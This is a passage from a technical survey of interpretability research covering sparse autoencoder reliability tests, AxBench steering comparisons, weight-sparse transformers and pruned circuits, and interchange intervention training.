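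An L1 penalty should help, because the two-atom solution has a total strength of 14.1 instead of 10. Adding one to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across runs from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. However, 73% of the new top 50 were still only partly aligned with $v$, and the number of partly aligned latents per run rose from 65 to 1,307. The runs still divided the direction into pieces, and the penalty's main effect was to make those pieces more consistent across runs.

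A cleaner fix is to remove $v$ before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Agreement across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the instability among the top-ranked latents but not in the rest of the dictionary.

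The dominant direction also inflates the standard measure of reconstruction. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside $v$ unexplained. Several widely used public dictionaries, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, show little of this problem, partly because of how their makers prepared the activations.

Excluding latents aligned with $v$ from the ranking also made it more useful for interventions. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five latents chosen from the top 50. With the original ranking, this never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the corrected ranking, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively.

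### A test with known features

Two runs can learn the same wrong atoms, so agreement between runs cannot show that features are real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and generated each activation vector as a sum of about 20 of them with varying strengths. The autoencoders had 3,200 atoms and about 20 active latents, matching the data.

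In the simpler version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find the features, and the other three autoencoders failed because of their methods. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the softer sparsity constraints of these three methods allow more alternative solutions.

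In the more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare, with frequencies from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages count rare and common features equally. Under this distribution, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An autoencoder can therefore describe much of what happens on a typical input and still miss most of the features. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for something the model rarely does.

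The features in this test occurred independently, and Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make recovery even harder. But crowding may make the test harder than reality, since 20 active features in 100 dimensions are more crowded than, for example, 160 active latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. The results show that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well while recovering almost none of the true features, but they do not measure how many features autoencoders miss in a language model.

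### Autoencoders with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three versions that were restricted in what they could learn. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random initial atoms, so training can change only when and how strongly each latent is active. A *frozen encoder* keeps its random initial directions for detecting features, while the atoms and activation thresholds still learn. A *soft-frozen decoder* lets the atoms move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If the standard tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned real features, the fully trained version should score much higher than the other three.

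The table shows the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score measures how accurately the best single latent predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. The editing test swaps latent values between, for instance, "Paris" and "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
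|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also came close to the fully trained one on automated interpretability. In this test, one language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict whether the latent is active on new texts. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5.

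Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random baselines match trained autoencoders holds for each test taken separately, but no single baseline in the table matches the trained version on every test. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does badly on editing, and the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder. Across the models and layers they tested, the trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and it explained significantly more variance in all 30.

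The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. An atom that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, which can raise its similarity to that feature from about 0 to 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such an atom has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to the feature, but 0.6 is still a good deal of learning. With a stricter limit of 0.95, an atom can reach only about 0.31. The probing score then fell to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68, so even very limited learning gives fairly high scores.

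Each test has a weakness. Probing picks the best of tens of thousands of latents, and some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, much as 512 random words were enough to classify birds in a concept bottleneck. The editing test trains a mask to select which latents to exchange, so the mask may account for some of the success. At layer 19 of the same model, all versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test barely distinguished them.

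The interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder have a fully trained encoder, so their interpretable latents are not surprising. The frozen encoder is a more informative test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Even these can be explained by how the trained language model's activations are organised. Similar texts have nearby activations, so a random direction with a high threshold can pick out a group of related texts. The resulting latent is interpretable, although the model may not use that direction.

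In 2025, Heap and colleagues ran the reverse test, randomising the language model instead of the autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders found features even in these random transformers. The input text is still structured, and a random network gives different activations to different words. A latent that responds to one word or a group of similar words can therefore reflect the text alone, so an interpretable latent does not prove that the language model learned the feature during training.

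If an autoencoder with random parts can get a good score on these tests, a good score is weak evidence that a trained autoencoder has found the model's features. But the random autoencoder's score isn't evidence that the trained one has failed to find them. Korznikov and colleagues make the same point, and propose that new architectures should have to beat the frozen versions by a clear margin.

### Detecting and steering known concepts

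Another way to judge sparse autoencoders is to test whether they are useful. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with simpler methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the published labels of the autoencoders' latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

In the detection task, a method had to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that do not. In the steering task, it had to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and its fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings. The table shows averages over the four layers. For detection, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

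| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat the autoencoders on both tasks. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction.

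The last two rows show how much detection depends on the labels. Choosing the latent that best separated a set of labelled examples, instead of relying on the published label, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues accept that poor automatic labels partly explain the weak results. However, better detection did not improve steering. The gap is even larger for the linear probe, which detects concepts very well but steers very poorly, so autoencoders are not the only method that can find a direction that indicates a concept without producing it.

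The detection results also need some caution. A language model wrote the texts for the purpose, and a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the texts were fairly easy to tell apart by vocabulary.

### The reply to AxBench

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They argue that the latents were better than their labels, and relabel them using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics. They compare how often a latent is active in each post with that post's tags, check that the latent has some effect on the model's output, and keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They then steer Gemma 2 9B with these latents, choosing the best strength for each one.

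On several forums, steering came close to the score that AxBench had reported for LoRA but still fell short of prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions, and they describe steering with latents as a controlled way of damaging the model.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts and the autoencoder scores come from Stack Exchange tags such as "baseball". Prompting also did better on the tags than on the original labels, perhaps because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. The two studies also measure different things. AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well an autoencoder can steer towards it, while Jørgensen and Hansen start with all the latents and keep those that best match some tag. Their result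 shows that an autoencoder contains some good latents for steering, but not that it has one for whichever concept a user needs.

Another of their results is more relevant to whether features are real. When they dropped the check on each latent's effect and selected latents only by where they were active, steering got only slightly worse. Turning up a latent that was active on posts about a topic usually made the model write about that topic. This match between when a latent is active and what it causes is hard to explain as an accident of labelling. But the test used large, fixed steering strengths at every token, so it shows what the model does when pushed along a direction, not how it uses that direction in ordinary text.

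### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Similar disappointing results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the negative results concern only tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it or steer towards it. AxBench uses such tasks, as does a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues. They built 113 classification tasks and found that classifiers using autoencoder latents did no better than classifiers using the model's activations directly.

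Peng and colleagues see good reasons to expect sparse autoencoders to do worse than other methods on known concepts. An autoencoder computes its code from the model's activations, so the code can't contain information that the activations lack, and a classifier trained on the activations has at least as much to work with. For steering, one can simply prompt the model for the desired behavior.

Neither alternative helps a researcher who does not know which concept to ask about. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are useful here because they provide a long but searchable list of candidate concepts. In one of their examples, researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the latents that best predicted how many readers each headline attracted, and had a language model describe those latents. This method produced more statistically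 significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting, and human raters found them more helpful.

In another example, Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of sparse autoencoders to study a language model writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and that line ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and the researchers then confirmed this with interventions.

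In both examples, researchers use the autoencoder only to generate a hypothesis, which they then test by other means. They can check, without using the latent again, whether headlines with a certain property attract more readers. A latent that misses some of its cases, as absorbed latents do, is therefore much less harmful here than it would be in a detector. To test claims about the model's own computation, researchers have to intervene on that computation.

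Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider steering and detection the more important tasks, and that autoencoders may yet become competitive at them. Checking the features an autoencoder finds can expose false ones, but it cannot reveal those the autoencoder missed. In the synthetic tests, the missed features were mostly rare, and an auditor may care most about those. For example, a model may still represent deception even if a search through the latents finds nothing about it.

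## Training the language model itself to be sparse

A sparse autoencoder is fitted to a language model that was not trained to be sparse, so a poor fit could come from either the autoencoder or the language model. Researchers can instead train the language model itself to have sparse neurons or connections, which they can then study without fitting a second model. The drawback is that the sparse model is usually weaker and is not the one people use.

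### Two early attempts

Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers, which move information between tokens, with *MLP layers*, which process each token separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the MLP layers to

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} .$$

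Multiplying each activation by its softmax value leaves a single strong activation almost unchanged, so $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ becomes about $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$. Activity spread over many neurons shrinks much more, so $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ becomes $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$. This creates an incentive during training to represent each feature with its own neuron.

Evaluators then spent a minute or two looking at the texts that most activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a plausible meaning for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In a 64-layer model, the gap was much smaller, at 42% against 33%.

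On its own, SoLU made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard average and spread, restored the performance but could undo the constraint. SoLU shrinks $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ to $(0.37, 0.37, 0, 0)$, but normalisation turns both vectors into $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. A feature spread over two neurons can therefore reach the next layer at full strength while looking weak to anyone who inspects the neurons. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a trained model, and later wrote that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations.

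In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) fine-tuned pretrained networks with a learned *codebook* of vectors at each layer, and replaced the layer's output with the sum of the $k$ codebook vectors closest to it in direction. Each vector is either on or off, with no activation strength. The loss was the usual next-token loss plus the squared distance between the layer's output and its replacement.

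They tested this on number sequences generated by a simple machine with 100 states. Individual codes identified individual states with 97% precision, compared with 71% for the best neurons. Replacing the codes for one state with those for another shifted the network's predictions to match the new state. But the network with these codes scored only 64% on producing valid sequences, compared with 97% for the unconstrained network. On Wikipedia text, a model with 410 million parameters and eight active codes per attention head predicted tokens about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

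### Keeping most weights at zero

While SoLU and codebooks constrain activations, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI constrained the connections between units in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). A weight of zero means no connection. If each neuron has only a few connections, the network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons, and a person has fewer paths to trace.

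After each ordinary training update, the procedure keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction it keeps starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training. The optimiser still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a weight can become nonzero again if its update is large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The procedure also keeps only a quarter of the activations nonzero at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes.

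Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks that each require choosing between two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they pruned the model's *nodes*, which include neurons, the individual entries of attention vectors, and the points where a layer reads or writes one entry of the *residual stream* (a running vector, kept for each token, that all layers share). An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

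Every node gets a switch. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation over the training data, whatever the input. Gradient descent then looks for switch settings that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + c \cdot (\text{number of nodes left on}),$$

where $c$ sets the price of a node. A switch has no useful gradient, so the procedure borrows the slope of a smooth curve in its place. The result is the smallest circuit the search can find with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

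### Closing a string

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer respond. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects a quote. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it encodes the type.
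2. A later attention head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token, and averages the earlier tokens' *values*, giving more weight to better matches. Here the quote detector supplies the key and the type neuron supplies the value. The query is a positive constant.
3. The head therefore puts most of its weight on the opening mark and copies its type to the last token, where a positive number favours a double mark and a negative one a single mark.

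Suppose the opening mark has a match score of 5 and nine other tokens have scores of 0. The opening mark then gets $e^5/(e^5 + 9) = 94\%$ of the weight. If its value is $+1$ or $-1$ and the other values are 0, the head outputs $+0.94$ or $-0.94$.

Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three such circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and checked their descriptions by changing activations by hand. The neurons and attention entries in the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Only some of its nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data.

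A second circuit provides stronger evidence because it predicts a mistake. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and the complete, unpruned model did. If the circuit were only an artifact of pruning, the prediction would have had little reason to hold for the complete model. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which may mean they use the same averaging method.

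### Smaller circuits at a high price

Circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Part of this difference follows directly from the sparsity constraint, since the main measure of size is the number of edges. Ten neurons that each read from the same ten entries have 100 edges in a dense model, and far fewer if most weights are zero. But the circuits do matter to the sparse model's performance, since switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

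Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, which the comparison at equal loss does not show. They need more because computer chips multiply dense blocks of numbers efficiently and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues consider it unlikely that such models will ever reach the frontier, and they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both problems.

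### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Since people use dense models, Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to imitate existing dense ones. They connected the two with *bridges*. Before each attention or MLP layer, an encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts them back. Three losses join the ordinary pretraining loss:

- The converted activations should match the real ones, in both directions.
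- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model finishes the computation, the predictions should match those of the dense model alone.
- The same should hold if the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

In one test, the dense model received a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the quote-type entry in the sparse model to its single-quote value, converted the change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

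The researchers call these results preliminary. Bridge training makes the models interchangeable at the boundaries between layers, but they could still compute differently within a layer. The quote test shows that the bridge can translate one variable, but not that the dense model closes strings with a 12-node circuit.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a sparse model at all. They approximate a dense model's weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices, chosen to minimise

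$$\mathbb{E}\,\|hW - hAB\|^2$$

over activations $h$ from sample text, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. Each coordinate between $A$ and $B$ then reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and can serve as a node in a circuit. In tests that included a model with 27 billion parameters, this needed less than 1% of the data that trained replacement layers used to reach the same accuracy, and its circuits had fewer edges. It is much cheaper than sparse pretraining, but it is a post-hoc constraint again, and few edges are what it enforces.

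### Whether pruned circuits are faithful

The circuits help explain the sparse model only if pruning reveals its computation without changing it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that holding nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of this. Their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, in which each supposedly irrelevant node takes the value it has on some other input. They argue, though, that using averages is unlikely to make circuits look more interpretable than they are.

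A replication on the forum LessWrong gives reasons to doubt this. Its author trained sparse models on simple children's stories and pruned them for three language tasks. The main result mostly held up, even with circuit size measured in nodes instead of edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, but only some did on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable, but the author found several problems when comparing them with the unpruned models.

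One check compared a real task with a nonsense one. The real task was to complete prompts such as "when Rita went home," with "she", or with "he" after a male name. In the nonsense task, the right answer was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but a small and accurate circuit is clearly not enough to show that the model performs the task that way.

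Some nodes also changed roles. One responded positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the pruned one. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. In the pronoun circuit, an attention head that had focused on the name spread its attention evenly over all tokens after pruning. The circuit still worked because it used only values that were large at names and near zero elsewhere.

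The most direct evidence comes from prompts outside the set used for pruning. The task was to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". In every prompt used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so it worked equally well to either match the first person's gender or choose the opposite of the second person's. If both people are men, only the first rule gives "him". The full model was right 81% of the time on such same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts, which shows that they had isolated a rule the full model did not depend on.

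Layer normalisation is a partial explanation, as it was for SoLU. Pruning removes most of what the layers write to the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up what remains. A few nodes that contribute only slightly to the right answer in the full model can therefore determine the answer in the pruned one. When the author fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger model but worse in the smaller one, so normalisation isn't the whole problem.

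The author concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about weight-sparse training itself. The replication also departed from the original method by setting switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their average values, because this usually gave smaller circuits. The author now suspects that averages would have been more faithful, though they would have meant using about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun.

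These objections apply most to OpenAI's 16-fold reduction, which depends entirely on automatic pruning. They apply less to the bracket circuit, because it correctly predicted an error in the unpruned model. Nobody has yet shown that sparse models still have smaller circuits when the pruning method must also preserve the model's behaviour on new prompts.

### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights without pruning the model. They set one weight to zero, leave the rest intact, and record where in a large sample of text the predictions change. A language model then examines the affected passages and proposes up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short program. One rule is "the current token is *import* or *from*".

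To test a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not. Let $\Delta$ be the increase in loss when the weight is zero everywhere, $\Delta_f$ the increase that remains when it is restored where the rule applies, and $\Delta_{\neg f}$ the increase that remains when it is restored everywhere else. The score is

$$\min\!\left(1 - \frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta},\; \frac{\Delta_{\neg f}}{\Delta}\right).$$

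If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it leaves 0.00004 of that increase in the first case and 0.00038 in the second, the score is $\min(0.9, 0.95) = 0.9$. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all tokens.

They tested one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model by the LessWrong replication's author, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed the test on text the rule-writing model had not seen.

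| Model | One new sample | Reliably, over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Stories, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Stories, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Changing the model that wrote the rules moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points but never changed their order. The objections to pruning do not apply to this test, because it covers the training distribution and leaves every other weight in place.

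Part of the gap may arise because the effects of individual weights are harder to measure in dense models. Removing one weight from a dense model seldom has much effect, so noise can hide a real pattern. Barely half of the variation in scores between Pythia's weights persisted across samples, compared with 85–90% in the sparse models. Even so, a weight with a large and predictable effect is easier to study.

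Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation if the zeros count as explained. In a model with 99% zeros, that would be true even if nobody understood any of the nonzero weights. When only nonzero weights are counted, at least 85% still lack a reliable rule. Some may follow rules the method cannot express, because nearly all of its rules concern a token and its immediate neighbours. Even from a successful rule, we learn only when a weight matters and not what it computes.

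### Few active neurons

Other researchers leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons can be active. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories with the same TopK rule that sparse autoencoders use:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big).$$

Each MLP layer in the sparse model has 8,192 neurons, at most 8 of which are active for any token. On an automated interpretability test with a chance level of 0.5, its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 for a dense model of the same width and 0.605 for a narrower dense model with the same loss. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the narrower model to reach that loss.

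The researchers also looked for circuits behind 15 individual predictions. For 14 of them, 50 or fewer neurons could reproduce at least 95% of the model's probability for the right token, and the median was 12. They found these circuits by setting all other neurons to zero, one prompt at a time, so the doubts about pruning apply here too.

The model is more useful as a test of sparse autoencoders. By construction, the output of each MLP layer is a sum of at most 8 vectors from a fixed list, as an autoencoder assumes. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder with the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity on one layer's output. On average, the closest atom to each true vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.465 with it. Since the sparsity assumption holds here, it can't explain the autoencoder's low similarity. A *transcoder*, which predicts the layer's output from its input,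 reached 0.709. It has to reproduce what the layer does, not just find an economical way to rebuild the output.

### Fine-tuning a model around its autoencoder

An autoencoder's atoms can also become part of the model's computation. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, put a sparse autoencoder inside Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it. They wanted atoms that researchers could change one at a time, and overlap between atoms gets in the way. If $f_j$ and $f_k$ are atoms of length 1, and later layers read latent $k$ by taking the inner product with $f_k$, then adding $\delta$ to latent $j$ also shifts the reading of latent $k$ by

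$$\delta\,\langle f_j, f_k\rangle .$$

If two latents have an overlap of 0.3, adding 10 to one adds 3 to the reading of the other. Miller and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, an upper bound on the resulting output error shrinks as the average squared overlap falls.

They first fine-tuned an existing TopK autoencoder, with 65,536 atoms and 20 active latents, on the loss

$$\frac{\|\hat x - x\|}{\|x\|} + \lambda \sum_{j<k} \langle f_j, f_k\rangle^2 .$$

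To save computation, each step applied the penalty to only 1,024 randomly chosen atoms. The researchers then froze the atoms, inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26, and fine-tuned the model's attention layers and the autoencoder's encoder on mathematical word problems. No residual channel bypasses the autoencoder, so everything that later layers receive passes through its 20 active latents.

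The overlaps cannot all be zero, because the model has only 2,304 dimensions. For this many atoms, the typical overlap must be at least about 0.02. Random directions come close to that limit, so the penalty mostly has to undo alignment that training creates.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, did not differ significantly between the penalty strengths tested, including zero, so the penalty reduces accuracy little, if at all, on this task. The comparison does not measure the autoencoder's own effect on accuracy, because the model with no penalty also contained one.

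To test interventions, they found latents for 12 male first names and took 30 problems about men or boys. Whenever the latent for the name in the problem became active, they switched it off and added the atom for another name. A clean intervention should change the name but not the reasoning. The table shows how often the new name appeared over 3,960 combinations, along with two measures of side effects. Text overlap is the share of the original answer that remains in the same order. Latent shift measures how much the mix of active latents changed, so lower is better.

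| Penalty $\lambda$ | New name appears | Text overlap | Latent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| $10^{-6}$ | between the two extremes | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| $10^{-5}$ | between the two extremes | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 74.9% | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The penalty clearly made the swaps more successful. The evidence that it reduced side effects is much weaker, because the two intermediate penalties did worse than no penalty on both measures, and even the strongest penalty improved them only slightly. Accuracy on the word problems stayed about the same after the swaps, but the answers don't depend on anyone's name. A harder test would change a concept the calculation uses and check whether only the relevant steps change.

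One swap outside the main test shows how much a latent's effect can depend on context. The researchers replaced the latent for "Mike" with one that was most active on texts about aquariums and fish tanks. The model still solved the problem correctly, but it renamed the main character Aquaman.

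## Training a network to follow a given causal model

Sparsity limits how many units or connections a network uses, but not what they compute. Researchers who already have an algorithm in mind can impose more structure by training a network until certain units behave like certain variables of the algorithm, or by deciding in advance which part of the network will learn a particular skill.

### Interchange intervention training

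Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced *interchange intervention training*. It starts from a *causal model* of the task, which is a small program that states how each variable depends on others. Suppose the task is to add three digits $a$, $b$ and $c$. The method then works as follows:

1. Write the causal model. It first computes a partial sum $S = a + b$ and then the answer $S + c$.
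2. Choose a group of units in the network to represent $S$, say ten units in the second layer. This choice is the *alignment*.
3. Pick two inputs, a base such as 2, 3, 4 and a source such as 6, 1, 5.
4. Run the network on the source and save the values of the ten units.
5. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the ten units with the saved values before the later layers finish the computation.
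6. Make the same swap in the causal model. The source gives $S = 7$ and the base gives $c = 4$, so the expected answer is 11. Penalise the network for any other output.

Without the swap, the base gives 9 and the source gives 12. An output of 9 after the swap would suggest that the ten units have no effect, 12 that they carry the whole answer, and 13 that they carry only the first digit. The penalty added to the ordinary task loss is

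$$R = \sum_{b,\,s} \ell\big(C_{S \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

Here $C$ is the causal model, $N$ is the network, $U$ is the group of units, and $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs. The arrows mean that $S$ and $U$ take the values they have on the source $s$ while everything else comes from the base $b$. Both runs affect the output, so the weights below the ten units receive gradients from both.

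If $R$ is zero over all pairs of inputs, the causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning a swap in one always has the same effect as the matching swap in the other. In practice, researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of sampled swaps for which the effects match.

A network can give correct answers without passing this test. Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network that computes "$p$ and $q$" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two hidden units,

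$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q,$$

and answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs. Now take the base $p = 0, q = 1$ and copy in $h_1$ from the source $p = 1, q = 0$. In the causal model, both variables are now true. In the network, the sum is $0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95$, so it answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, and a single training update on one of them fixed all six.

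### The original experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tested the method on grids of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions in the training grids, such as a 2 at the top right, but they did in the test grids. The causal model identifies each digit, then uses the top-left one to select the answer. The researchers aligned each digit with one quarter of an early layer in an image classifier.

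| Training | Correct on test grids | Interchange accuracy on test grids |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Extra loss for reading each digit from its quarter | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Extra images made by swapping quarters | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange, same position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Interchange, also between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange between positions and extra loss | 96.0% | 96.6% |

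Almost all of the improvement came from swaps between positions. These swaps can put the activations for a 2 from the bottom left into the top right, a combination missing from the training grids. Swapping parts of the images themselves worked nearly as well, so much of the improvement probably comes from the causal model supplying correct answers for new combinations.

For a second task, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. With extra training sentences, BERT answered perfectly but had very low interchange accuracy. Interchange training brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%, as long as the aligned units were in layer 6 or later. A network can therefore solve this task without storing the intended variable in the aligned units, though low interchange accuracy for one alignment does not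 rule out that the variable is stored elsewhere.

### Units outside the alignment

The penalty only tests the aligned units. In the addition example, suppose the network also has one unit that adds $a$ to the answer and another that subtracts it. They cancel in every run, so the penalty can still be zero. But if we copy only the first unit's value from the source run, the answer changes from 9 to 13, even though that unit has no counterpart in the causal model.

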